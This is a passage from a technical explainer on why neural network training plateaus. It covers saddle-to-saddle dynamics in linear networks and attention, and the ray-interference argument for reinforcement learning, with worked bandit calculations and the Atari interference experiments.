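In the staircase example, the network is close to a saddle point during the flat stretch at an error of 5. It has learned the strongest pattern, and the other two strengths are almost zero. Researchers use the term "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" for movement from near one saddle point to near the next.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows why many networks have such a series of saddle points. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached the best solution available to it, and we add a second unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The network's output doesn't change. The gradient for the new incoming weights is zero because the outgoing weights are zero. If the activation function maps zero to zero, the gradient for the outgoing weights is also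 zero, because the new unit outputs zero. The larger network is therefore at a stationary point. If two units could do better than one, this point is usually a saddle point.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham count neurons, attention heads and the filters in image-processing networks as units. When saddle-to-saddle dynamics occur, the network effectively uses one or a few more units after each transition. A network with ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero, therefore learns functions with more and more kinks. Networks thus tend to learn simpler solutions first, meaning those that a smaller network of the same design could express.

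For this to happen, one unit or direction must grow well ahead of the others. In a linear network, one direction pulls ahead because the patterns differ in strength. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention without softmax, growth depends on a product of several small weights, so chance differences in the starting weights are enough. Suppose two attention heads each have a strength v that grows at a rate of v², one starting from 0.010 and the other from 0.009. When the stronger head reaches 1, the weaker one has reached only about 0.08. If both had grown at the same constant percentage rate, the weaker head would have reached 0.9.

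This distinction leads to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested in simulations:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Add more units | Little effect on the loss curve | Shorter plateaus |
| Make all patterns equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they do not disappear |
| Use larger random starting weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

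They also started a linear network with large weights that used only a few directions. The loss fell immediately and then reached a plateau, so a plateau can occur without tiny weights.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that the saddle points exist in a broad class of networks, but they analyse the movement between them only for two-layer networks. For deeper networks, they offer simulations and a conjecture. They also expect that tanh networks will not generally follow the full sequence. A tanh network behaves almost like a linear one when its weights are small, but less so as they grow. The close match that Saxe and colleagues found with tanh in 2013 may therefore depend partly on their task.

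*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that, along the fastest way out of the first saddle point, the strongest direction in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other. The guaranteed factor is only 2 at layer 16, but the result suggests the same bias towards using few directions.

### Hidden units that stay interchangeable

An older explanation of plateaus does not depend on weights near zero. Rawal and DeWeese trace it to mathematical work in 1995 by Biehl and Schwarze and by Saad and Solla. In these studies, a fixed network called the teacher produces the correct answers, and a second network, the student, learns to imitate it from a stream of fresh examples. Ideally, each hidden unit in the student comes to match a different unit in the teacher.

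At first, however, the student can reduce its error by making all its hidden units resemble a mixture of the teacher's units. The student's units then duplicate one another, so they have to specialize to reduce the error further.

Hidden units are slow to specialize because they are interchangeable. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. If two units have exactly the same weights, they receive the same gradient and remain identical throughout training. Random initialization makes them slightly different, and this difference has to grow before the units can specialize. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. If the difference starts at a thousandth of its final size and doubles every 100 steps, it needs about 1,000 steps to reach that size, and half of the growth happens in the last 100.

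Fukumizu and Amari showed in 2000 that redundant hidden units create families of saddle points. Yoshida and Okada later found that the length of the plateau, and whether it is visible at all, can depend strongly on how the inputs are correlated. Symmetry among hidden units makes a plateau possible but does not by itself determine how long it lasts.

The first departure from zero can also involve several features at once. Rawal and DeWeese analyse a teacher with several hidden features and a single output. As the student leaves the saddle point, these features all grow together along one shared direction, in proportions fixed by the teacher and the correlations among the inputs. One drop in the loss therefore need not correspond to one feature, although the student may separate the features later.

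### Linear attention

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to a simple kind of in-context learning. Each training sequence contains pairs (x, y), where x is a list of numbers and y is a weighted sum of them. The weights are fixed within a sequence but change between sequences, so to predict the y for a final x, the network must work out the relationship from the earlier pairs.

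The loss curve of this one-layer linear attention network depends on how the designer represents the query and key weights. Theorists often merge them into one matrix. Each attention head then multiplies two sets of trainable weights, the value weight and the merged matrix, and the network behaves exactly like a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of numbers in the sequence. The loss stays on a single plateau for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial weight size, then drops once.

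Real transformers keep queries and keys separate. A head's contribution is then a product of three sets of weights, as in a three-layer network, and the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. In one experiment, x had four entries, with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four perpendicular directions, and each sequence contained 31 example pairs. The theory predicts plateaus at losses of about 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. Six runs from different random starts matched these levels well.

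At each drop, one more attention head learned to use one more direction, beginning with the direction of greatest variance. The time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so the direction with variance 0.1 takes about 16 times as long as the one with 0.4. If training stops before the last drop, the network predicts y as well as it can using only the directions it has learned.

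Each head in this network had one query number and one key number per position, whereas heads in real transformers have many. Zhang, Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an eight-entry x and larger heads. The loss had eight clear plateaus with one query-key pair per head, four with two pairs, and two with four pairs. All the pairs in a head share a value weight, and once this weight grows, the remaining pairs learn faster. The number of visible plateaus therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

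With softmax restored, networks with merged weights still had one drop, and those with separate weights had several. Between the drops, learning slowed noticeably but did not always stop.

*Focus and Dilution* (2026) reports a related delay in an attention model that starts with weights of size ε. The query and key weights stay close to their initial size while the other weight matrices line up along a single direction, within a time of about log(1/ε). While those other weights are near zero, changing the attention has almost no effect on the loss. The equations that Zucchet and colleagues derived for sparse attention give the same order, with the output matrix changing first.

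### Transitions in the spectrum of the weights

Some physicists look for a transition in the weights. When a large weight matrix W is random, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which measure how much it stretches different directions, fill a predictable, continuous band. As training adds structure, one eigenvalue can separate from the band, and the corresponding direction then carries information about the task. In the limit of infinitely large matrices, this separation happens at an exact threshold, so it is a phase transition in the strict sense.

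*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) calculates this threshold for a network with a single weight matrix that learns from a teacher with one pattern. Each training step multiplies the random part of the weights by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, and moves the rest towards the teacher. For a square matrix with the paper's standard random initialization and a variance setting of 1, the eigenvalue separates when (1 − η)^t falls below one half, where t is the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens at step 69.

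The loss has no plateau in this model, because the gap between the student's and teacher's weights shrinks by 1 per cent at every step. By step 69 the loss has fallen to about a quarter of its initial value. A sharp transition in the spectrum can therefore mark when a direction in the weights becomes distinguishable from noise, but it isn't evidence that performance suddenly improved. Park, Bocchi and colleagues report that similar alignment appears in deep networks trained on real data.

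### How far the theory reaches

The exact formulas apply mainly to very small starting weights, while networks in practice usually start with larger ones. Zhang, Singh and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights in linear attention. Larger weights shortened every plateau, and the largest removed the staircase, so the loss fell fastest at the beginning. Intermediate sizes gave a mixture of the two shapes. The researchers suggest that the bump in the loss when language models form induction heads looks like such a mixture, but a similar curve does not show that those models were passing a saddle point.

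The theory also assumes tiny steps that use all the data, whereas practical training uses small, noisy batches. Noise can push a network away from a saddle point, and Rawal and DeWeese cite proofs that this makes escape efficient when the loss curves downwards in some direction. When a network with three or more layers starts with weights near zero, the loss may have no such curvature there, so we cannot tell from those proofs how much faster noise makes the escape.

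However, saddle-to-saddle learning can still occur when gradients are noisy. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues, studies gradient descent with noisy gradient estimates. For inputs of +1 and −1, it measures a target's difficulty by its leap, the largest number of new inputs the network must combine in one stage. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one input, while the parity x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training time grows roughly as d² for a leap of 1 or 2 and as d³ for a leap of 3, where d is the number of inputs. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks learning certain functions of normally distributed inputs, with extra conditions on the training procedure, and show that these networks move from saddle to saddle.

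Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient does not necessarily mean a small step. The formulas for plateau length therefore do not apply directly to networks trained with Adam, including the moving-sum network.

Leaving a saddle point does not always improve performance on new data. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), very small networks trained on 100 examples went through a plateau and then came close to the best solution. Much later, they moved to one that fitted noise in the training examples.

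Researchers have checked parts of the theory in more realistic networks. Rawal and DeWeese cite experiments on image networks of several designs, including vision transformers, in which the loss fell in steps when the experimenters varied the starting weights or how strongly the networks' internal features changed during training. These results support the staircase shape and the importance of scale, but they are weaker evidence for the predicted order and timing, which depend on the strengths of the patterns. Researchers can calculate these strengths from the data before training a linear network, but nobody has an equivalent list of patterns and strengths for a language model trained on ordinary text.

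## The ray-interference argument

The linear networks learned from a fixed set of data. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data, so what it can already do affects what it learns next. Schaul and colleagues, a group at DeepMind, argue that this can also make a network learn one thing at a time. Their argument has two premises:

- **Interference:** the objective is a sum of parts, and a step that improves one part makes another worse.
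- **Coupling:** the agent learns a part more slowly when it performs badly on it.

They consider each of these conditions fairly harmless on its own. When both hold, the agent improves fastest at the part it already does best, and its performance on the other parts gets worse. Once it has mastered the first part, it succeeds so rarely at the next that it has almost nothing to learn from, and its total performance plateaus. The name "ray interference" comes from their example's plot of learning directions, which looks a little like a ray, the flat-bodied fish.

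### Two tasks that share one parameter

The smallest example has two situations and two actions. Suppose a lamp shows red or green equally often. Pressing the left button earns a reward of 1 when the lamp is red, pressing the right button earns 1 when it is green, and the wrong button earns nothing. Researchers call this kind of task a contextual bandit. Let J₁ be the agent's probability of pressing the correct button on red, and J₂ its probability on green. The objective is their sum, J = J₁ + J₂, which is at most 2.

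The agent has three parameters. θ₁ matters only on red and θ₂ only on green, while θ₃ is a general preference for the left button, whatever the colour:

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)

J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope is σ(1 − σ). If a stands for J₁(1 − J₁) and b for J₂(1 − J₂), the gradients are

∇J₁ = a × (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = b × (0, 1, −1)

The third entries have opposite signs, because a stronger preference for the left button helps on red and hurts on green. Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

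ρ = (∇J₁ · ∇J₂) / (|∇J₁| |∇J₂|)

A negative ρ means interference, zero means the parts are independent, and a positive ρ means learning one part helps the other. Here the dot product of the gradients is −ab and their lengths are √2a and √2b, so ρ = −1/2 whatever the parameters are, and the two parts interfere throughout training even though they share only one parameter.

### How fast each success rate changes

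On-policy training moves the parameters along the sum of the two gradients. With very small steps and averages over many attempts, each success rate changes at a speed equal to the product of its own gradient with that sum:

speed of J₁ = 2a² − ab

speed of J₂ = 2b² − ab

The first term in each line is what the agent gains from practising that colour, and the second is what it loses from practising the other one.

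Both speeds are zero when each success rate is either 0 or 1, which gives four fixed points. The point (0, 0) is unstable because small success rates eventually grow. The point (1, 1) is the optimum and attracts nearby runs. The other two, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are saddle points, where the agent has learned one colour perfectly and always fails on the other.

Training stays near these saddle points for longer than it would near the one on the surface x² − y², where the distance along the escape direction grows at a constant percentage rate. Near (0, 1), if J₂ is exactly 1, J₁ grows at a rate of about 2J₁², so its percentage growth rate is proportional to J₁. The time to escape is therefore about 1/(2J₁), where J₁ is the starting value, instead of a multiple of the logarithm of 1/J₁. From J₁ = 0.001, it takes about 506 units of time to reach 1/2, in units where the learning rate is 1.

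Schaul and colleagues classify the four corners with a standard test based on the slopes of the speeds, but the matrix in their appendix contains the slopes of rescaled speeds. The slopes of the actual speeds are all zero at the corners, which is why escape is so slow. Their classification is still correct, as can be checked from the signs of the speeds near each corner.

### Formal definitions of a plateau and a winner

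Formally, a run is at an ε-plateau when three conditions hold:

0 ≤ dJ/dt ≤ ε,  d²J/dt² = 0,  d³J/dt³ > 0

The first condition limits the speed of improvement to ε, so a smaller ε means a flatter plateau. The other two conditions require the curve to change from bending downwards to bending upwards at that point. Without them, the slow approach to the optimum at the end of training would also count as a plateau.

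In the lamp task, the acceleration is zero wherever J₁ + J₂ = 1. On this line a equals b, so the speed is

ε = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)²

This is 0.016 at J₁ = 0.1 and 0.0002 at J₁ = 0.01. The crossing is a plateau only when J₁ is below about 0.37 or above about 0.63. Between those values, learning switches from speeding up to slowing down at the crossing.

A winner-take-all region is a set of parameter values where one part improves and no other part does:

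speed of Jₖ > 0, and speed of every other part ≤ 0

In the lamp task, J₁ falls when 2a < b, and J₂ falls when 2b < a. When both success rates are close to zero, a is almost equal to J₁ and b to J₂, so the agent gets worse at its weaker colour whenever it is more than twice as good at the other.

On a graph of J₁ against J₂, this condition covers two wedges of about 26.6 degrees, one beside each axis. If all directions from the origin are equally likely, the chance of starting in a winner-take-all region is the wedges' share of the 90 degrees available, which Schaul and colleagues put at about 59 per cent. If J₁ and J₂ were instead independent and uniformly distributed over the same small range, the chance would be 50 per cent.

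An agent that chose between two buttons at random would succeed half the time, so starting near the origin is artificial here. Schaul and colleagues concede this but argue that low initial success is plausible when an agent must choose among many courses of action.

### One run in numbers

Suppose J₁ starts at 0.05 and J₂ at 0.15. Then a is 0.0475 and b is 0.1275. Since 2a is less than b, the run begins in a region where green wins. J₂ rises at a speed of 0.026, and J₁ falls at 0.0015. Integrating the two equations numerically gives the rest of the run:

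| Time | J₁ (red) | J₂ (green) | Total J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 53 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 95 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 148 | 0.017 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 172 | 0.047 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 186 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 194 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 |

While the agent learns green, J₁ falls to about an eighth of its starting value. The total, J₁ + J₂, then stays within 5 per cent of 1 from about time 16 to time 174, most of the run. At time 95, the run crosses the line J₁ + J₂ = 1 at a speed of 0.00012, nearly a thousand times slower than its fastest progress around time 5. But J₁ has been growing since time 53, and it more than doubles between times 95 and 148, which adds only 0.01 to the total.

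A run that starts with both success rates at 0.1 has the same initial total as the lopsided run but no plateau. Both rates reach 0.9 by time 27, while the lopsided run takes seven times as long. Schaul and colleagues found that about half of the runs starting from a total of 0.2 hit a plateau with ε of roughly 0.0001 or less, which they associate with learning at least ten times more slowly than necessary.

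They also state that a plateau delays learning by on the order of 1/ε steps. The delay is shorter than that in the lamp task. Integrating the equations near a saddle point gives a delay of about 1.9/√ε, so a plateau that is a hundred times flatter lasts about ten times as long.

### Training without interference

To test the first premise, Schaul and colleagues removed the shared parameter, so that the agent learned the two colours separately. Training a separate network for each colour has the same effect. The speeds become a² and b², and neither success rate can fall. From the lopsided start, J₂ reaches 1/2 at time 9 and J₁ at time 25, and both are above 0.9 by time 38. In Schaul and colleagues' simulations, removing the interference eliminated the ray-interference pattern.

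The saddle points remain, however. Learning each colour is now equivalent to the earlier two-button task, so coupling alone can still cause a long wait after a bad start. Interference makes such waits common because it pulls runs with a moderately uneven start towards a saddle point.

Separate parameters also offer less protection when an agent's actions affect which situations it meets. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2002) describes an agent that moves between two states. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays in the first state, 2 for each step it stays in the second, and nothing for moving between them. The policy has a separate parameter for each state, and the agent initially spends 80 per cent of its time in the first.

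The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the time spent in that state, so the agent learns to stay in the first state sooner. This leaves it even less time in the second. Before it learns the better policy, the share of time in the second state falls from 20 per cent to about one part in ten million, and the average reward stays on an extremely flat plateau at 1. This cannot happen in the lamp task, because the agent's choices do not affect the next colour.

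A single situation with several actions can trap an agent too. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* describes a 2020 simulation that spent about eight million iterations near an inferior option. Mei and Osband attribute this kind of trap to options that are worse than the agent's current favourite. These options lower the average reward, which makes the favourite look better than average, so the agent chooses it even more often. These examples do not contradict ray interference, but they show that an on-policy plateau is not enough to diagnose it.

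### Training without coupling

To test the second premise, Schaul and colleagues kept the shared parameter and changed how the agent obtained its data. In one version, training was off-policy: the agent chose its buttons uniformly at random instead of following its current policy, so poor performance no longer meant few successful examples. In another, the network learned from correct answers. Neither version showed ray interference, whereas about 20 per cent of ordinary on-policy runs passed through a plateau with ε of 0.00001 or less.

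Supervised networks can have a lot of interference without stalling. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that gradients of different tasks often conflict more frequently late in training, while the loss keeps falling steadily. This fits the claim that interference alone does not cause the plateau, though it comes from a very different experiment.

The supervised version of the lamp task has the same interference, with ρ = −1/2. Its objective is the log-likelihood, log J₁ + log J₂, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Schaul and colleagues prove that learning on this objective never speeds up, so its learning curve has no plateau under the formal definition.

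### Why supervised accuracy can still stall

The proof covers the log-likelihood but not the success rates themselves. Under supervised training, those change at these speeds:

speed of J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁)(1 − 2J₁ + J₂)

speed of J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂)(1 − 2J₂ + J₁)

Schaul and colleagues derive these formulas but do not use them to examine accuracy. The calculation below follows from their equations, but they do not report it.

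When J₁ is close to zero, the last bracket in the second line is nearly 1 − 2J₂. It is positive when J₂ is below 1/2 and negative above that, so J₂ settles near 1/2. At that value, training on green raises green's score exactly as fast as training on red lowers it through the shared preference for the left button. Total accuracy therefore stalls near 1/2, while J₁ grows exponentially at a rate of about 1.5.

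If J₂ starts low enough, accuracy first rises towards 1/2, then slows down and later accelerates, which meets the formal definition of a plateau. The loss keeps falling by about 1.5 per unit of time throughout this slowdown, so it has no plateau. This is another case where the choice of measure affects whether a plateau appears.

The supervised equations have extra fixed points at (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), although Schaul and colleagues state that the optimum is the only one. This is true of the log-likelihood, which diverges to negative infinity at those points and keeps changing near them. In terms of accuracy, both kinds of training have saddle points and differ mainly in how long a run stays near one.

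The table gives the time J₁ takes to rise from 0.001 to 1/2, from numerical integration with the same learning rate for both methods:

| Starting value of J₂ | Supervised | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | about 4 | about 840 |
| 0.5 | about 5.5 | about 166,000 |

With green already learned, the on-policy wait is of order 1/J₁, while the supervised wait is of order log(1/J₁). The second row is more extreme because the on-policy agent still has to learn green. While it does, J₁ falls from 0.001 to about 0.000007, and the agent spends almost the whole wait recovering from such low values. In that row, dividing the starting J₁ by ten adds only about 1.5 units to the supervised time but makes the on-policy time about a hundred times longer.

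On-policy and supervised training also differ in which task interference harms. When both success rates are low, on-policy training reduces the lower one. Supervised training can only reduce the higher one, because the network makes larger corrections on the task it gets wrong more often. Starting from J₁ = 0.001 and J₂ = 0.998, supervised training lowers J₂ to about 0.95 while it raises J₁.

The supervised network's loss has no plateau, but its accuracy can plateau briefly. The contrast in the paper still holds, but the claim that supervised learning has no plateaus is too broad even for this example.

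### The coupling function

Schaul and colleagues extend the argument to any objective whose parts have gradients of the form

∇Jₖ = fₖ(Jₖ) × vₖ(θ)

The vector v depends on the parameters and gives the gradient's direction. The coupling function f scales the gradient and depends only on how well the agent already performs on that part. For on-policy learning in the lamp task, f is J(1 − J). For supervised learning, f is 1 − J and scales the gradient of log J.

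Every coupling function is zero at perfect performance, since nothing remains to learn. If it is also zero at the worst performance, as J(1 − J) is, the objective has a saddle point wherever the agent has mastered all the other parts and always fails at this one. Schaul and colleagues show that a plateau must lie near the saddle point under some smoothness assumptions, including that the direction v changes little there.

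With two parts, J₁ stalls or falls when

f₁|v₁| + ρf₂|v₂| ≤ 0

This can happen only if ρ is negative. When J₁ is close enough to zero, f₁ is so small that the negative second term outweighs it, as long as the agent still has something to learn about the second part. A winner-take-all region therefore always exists beside the boundary J₁ = 0. The inequality depends on both premises, because coupling makes f₁ small and interference makes the second term negative.

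The parts could be separate tasks, levels of a game, different opponents, or rewards that an agent can collect only once. Schaul and colleagues think that in many such problems, an incompetent agent generates so little useful data that f is close to zero at the start. This is a plausible argument for applying the theory to larger systems, but it relies on their assumption that performance alone determines how fast the agent learns.

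Training methods differ in their coupling functions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Each method multiplies the gradient of the success rate by a different weight. GRPO, which is widely used to train language models to reason, divides by the spread of the rewards in a group of attempts, which gives hard problems more weight. The paper's method, MaxRL, makes T attempts and averages the updates from only the successful ones.

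Applied to a single choice between two buttons, with no interference, these weights imply the following times for the success rate to rise from 0.001 to 1/2:

| Training method | Coupling function | Time |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, expected reward | J(1 − J) | 1,013 |
| The same with 10 per cent random choices | (0.9J + 0.05)(1 − J) | 86 |
| GRPO | √(J(1 − J)) | 63 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | (1 − J)(1 − (1 − J)¹⁶) | 68 |
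| MaxRL, 128 attempts | (1 − J)(1 − (1 − J)¹²⁸) | 14 |
| Supervised, log-likelihood | 1 − J | 7.9 |

The times assume average updates and the same learning rate, so they compare the shapes of the functions, not the methods' performance in practice. GRPO and MaxRL shorten the wait, but their coupling functions are still zero at J = 0. If every attempt fails, MaxRL has no successful attempt to learn from. Random choices remove the zero because the agent then sometimes finds the right button, even if its policy never would. Schaul and colleagues use the same 10 per cent mixture as their illustration.

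*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also tests the difference on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network either learned from the correct label or received a reward of 1 for a correct guess. It improved steadily with labels, but with ordinary reward learning it made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even when it could guess many times per photograph. MaxRL performed nearly as well as training with labels once it had enough guesses.

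This is good evidence that coupling matters in a realistic image network. But the experiment doesn't test interference, because it didn't separate the competing parts of the task and because rare successes also make the updates noisy.

### Eight tasks instead of two

With more tasks, an agent has more saddle points to pass. Each task can be completely learned or completely unlearned, so eight tasks allow up to 254 combinations in which the agent has learned some but not all of them. A training run passes close to only a few of these.

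Schaul and colleagues simulated a bandit with eight situations and eight actions. Most runs learned about three of the eight tasks before their first plateau, which suggests they did not start in a winner-take-all region. After that, the agent typically learned one task at a time, so the learning curve looked like a staircase. Each plateau lasted much longer than the last, and the lengths grew roughly exponentially.

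They offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the last tasks lose out to others for the longest time. By the time the agent starts learning them, interference has reduced its performance on them far below the starting level, and coupling makes the next stage correspondingly slow. The two-colour equations support this because they produce the same effect and make the wait very sensitive to how far performance on the weaker task has fallen.

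The second explanation is that learning the new task conflicts with retaining the old ones. A training step that improves the new task may damage the old ones, and the next step repairs the damage. Only changes that leave the old tasks unaffected last, and fewer such changes remain as the agent masters more tasks. This explanation predicts long plateaus even if performance on the new task has not fallen. An experimenter could test the two explanations against each other by pausing a run before a late plateau, restoring the next task to its initial success rate without disturbing the others, and resuming training.

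Adding actions has the opposite effect when the number of situations and the initial performance are held fixed. The additional actions are wrong in every situation, so learning to avoid them in one helps in all the others. Shared parameters can therefore help or hurt, depending on the tasks. Schaul and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks did not change the qualitative behaviour of the bandit.

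### The likeness to linear networks

Schaul and colleagues note that the staircases look much like those of linear networks trained on fixed data. They suggest that the second layer of a linear network also faces changing inputs, because the first layer changes as it learns. If the hidden units start out correlated, the patterns might compete for them, so that the strongest takes over first.

They call this interpretation speculative. They do not think low performance slows learning in the same way in linear networks. It is also unclear whether learning one pattern undoes progress on another, or whether a strong pattern simply masks a weaker one's signal.

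The exact solution for linear networks supports the doubt about interference, since a network can learn aligned patterns in stages even though they do not affect each other. Its support for the doubt about coupling is less clear. A weak pattern does grow slowly in these networks, but larger starting weights can remove this delay without changing the data. An on-policy agent with a low success rate, by contrast, lacks successful examples regardless of the size of its weights. Linear networks and on-policy agents can therefore show the same stepwise learning curve for different reasons.

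### Detecting ray interference

When the parts of the objective can be measured separately, Schaul and colleagues suggest looking for parts that stall while others improve, and that start improving only later. A researcher can then train a separate network on each part with the same fixed data. If a part that had stalled now improves from the beginning, competition in the shared network is a likely cause of the stall.

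When only the total is available, the starting point is a plateau in individual runs, since averaging over runs can hide it. They then propose two control experiments:

- **Reduce interference** by changing the network's capacity or structure.
- **Reduce coupling** by fixing the distribution of the data or by learning more off-policy.

If the plateaus disappear in both experiments, they were probably due to ray interference. Either result alone has other explanations. An agent that rarely finds any reward may stall even on a single task, and better data would help it too. A larger network may leave an ordinary saddle point sooner. The strongest evidence would combine the control experiments with direct measurements showing that ρ is negative and that parts get worse just before the plateau.

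Schaul and colleagues point out that an agent can learn its tasks in sequence without visible plateaus, so a smooth curve does not rule out sequential learning. They also say that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning, perhaps because common techniques already reduce one of the two ingredients of ray interference. They propose interference between skills as a possible reason for plateaus in Atari games, but do not test this in the 2019 paper.

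### Proposed remedies

Some proposed remedies reduce interference. A network can have separate modules or output layers for different tasks, or a gate that chooses which units to use. Researchers can also alter conflicting gradients or bring the tasks' losses to a similar scale. Or they can train one network per task and then train a single network to imitate them all. Most of these methods require knowing the component tasks in advance. When the tasks are unknown, Schaul and colleagues suggest training a diverse population of agents, in the hope that different agents learn different skills.

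Other remedies reduce coupling by mixing in exploratory actions or experience from other agents, replaying rare experiences more often, or rewarding partial progress. *POPE* (2026) invokes ray interference to explain why language models stall on hard problems, and it uses human-written solutions to guide some of the model's attempts. Off-policy learning has a reputation for causing difficulties, and its benefit here surprised some of the team behind the 2019 paper.

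Some common practices could make the problem worse. A curriculum that favours tasks on which the agent has recently improved gives it even more practice at what it is already learning fastest. Selecting the fastest learners from a population can have a similar effect, since agents that are good at one thing may crowd out the others.

Schaul and colleagues also consider the natural gradient a plausible remedy. It measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, rather than how much the parameters change. For a single choice between two buttons, it divides the gradient J(1 − J) by J(1 − J), which cancels the coupling. The score then rises at a constant speed, and the success rate takes about 6.9 units of time to get from 0.001 to 1/2. In the two-state example, Kakade found that the natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster than the ordinary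 gradient.

These calculations used exact gradients, but a real agent has to estimate the gradient from its own attempts, and its estimates are unreliable for actions it almost never tries. The guarantees for the natural gradient are also clearest when every situation has its own parameters. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the natural gradient reaches the best policy in that setting, with a bound that does not depend on how unevenly the agent visits different situations. But the interference in the lamp task comes from shared parameters, which that setting lacks.

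The method of Mei and Osband has a similar limitation. It gives less weight to actions that did worse than average, especially rare ones, which removes the trap that bad options create. In its limiting form, and for starting points where the best option has a reasonable share of the remaining probability, the time to leave the trap is at most

(4K / (Δε₀)) × log(probability of favourite / probability of best option)

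Here K is the number of options, Δ is the difference in reward between the best option and the favourite, and ε₀ is the starting probability of choosing anything other than the favourite. The logarithm is a large improvement on the exponential waits that can occur with ordinary policy gradients, but the bound still grows in inverse proportion to ε₀. The method removes the competition between options but leaves much of the coupling in place.

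Mei and Osband also show that their method's guarantee doesn't extend to networks that share parameters across situations, by constructing a case in which the method can settle on an inferior policy. In a test with handwritten digits, however, a network with shared parameters recovered from bad starting points faster with their method than with ordinary policy gradients, which suggests that the method can still help such networks.

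## Where ray interference has been tested

Schaul and colleagues did not test their suggestion about ray interference in Atari games. A year later, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues looked for ray interference in those games in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020).

### A second network for the rest of the game

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and avoids obstacles in a series of rooms, and points are rare. Fedus and colleagues trained an agent called Rainbow on the game, with an extra reward for exploring. Rainbow predicts the future reward of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It learns from its own earlier games, stored in a replay buffer. The agent quickly reached a score of 6,600 and then stopped improving.

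The agent may have got stuck because it never found out what came next, or because learning about the later rooms damaged its play in the earlier ones. To test this, Fedus and colleagues trained a second network, which shared no parameters with the first, only on the later part of the game, starting every game where the first network had got stuck. The second network scored up to 14,500, and it got past the plateau whether it began with random weights or a copy of the first network's weights.

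Lack of exploration can't be the whole explanation, because the first agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau. Neither longer training nor doubling the network's capacity got the agent past 6,600.

Fedus and colleagues then repeated the experiment across the standard collection of Atari games. They started the second network from the point in a stored game where the score first reached its maximum.

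| Change | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Second Rainbow network, one starting position | +25 per cent |
| Second Rainbow network, several starting positions | +12 per cent |
| Second network for DQN, a simpler agent | +17 per cent |
| Original Rainbow agent, trained twice as long | +3 per cent |

The second Rainbow network improved the score in three quarters of the games. Fedus and colleagues report a median gain of 7.4 per cent in one place and no gain in another for a single network with double the capacity. Both figures are well below 25 per cent.

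They also measured interference more directly in four games. They divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment and recorded how its prediction errors changed on the others. In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced the errors elsewhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on all the others. Q*bert was more like Pong, and Breakout more like Montezuma's Revenge. These results agree with the earlier finding that a second network helped in Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in the other two games. But four games are a small sample, and a larger prediction error does not always mean worse play.

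### What the Atari test leaves open

The second network has its own parameters, which removes interference with the opening of the game. It also starts every game at the plateau, which changes the data it learns from. The first agent has to play the opening well to reach the later rooms, so the new experience it gets depends on how well it currently plays. This is a form of coupling, even though Rainbow also learns from old games and is not strictly on-policy. The second network gets data from the later rooms in every game, however badly it plays.

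The controls for training time and capacity do not separate these two changes, because those agents still started each game from the beginning. Fedus and colleagues note that their method resembles Go-Explore, which returns an agent to the edge of what it has already reached and lets it explore from there. Go-Explore made progress in difficult games, so the new starting position may account for part of the gain.

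Two further experiments could separate the causes. One would keep a single network but start half its games at the plateau, which would weaken coupling and leave interference in place. The other would train a second network only on the experience the first agent had collected beyond the plateau, which would remove interference with the opening but keep the data limited.

The harm also runs in the opposite direction from the two-colour lamp task, where the stronger skill suppresses the weaker one. Fedus and colleagues describe training on later rooms damaging the opening, which the agent already plays well. They found that Rainbow trained almost entirely on the opening at first, then on a mixture of segments, and later swung between them. This resembles ordinary forgetting and is close to Schaul and colleagues' second explanation for long late plateaus, that learning a new task conflicts with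 retaining the old ones.

### Pass@k and groups of failed attempts

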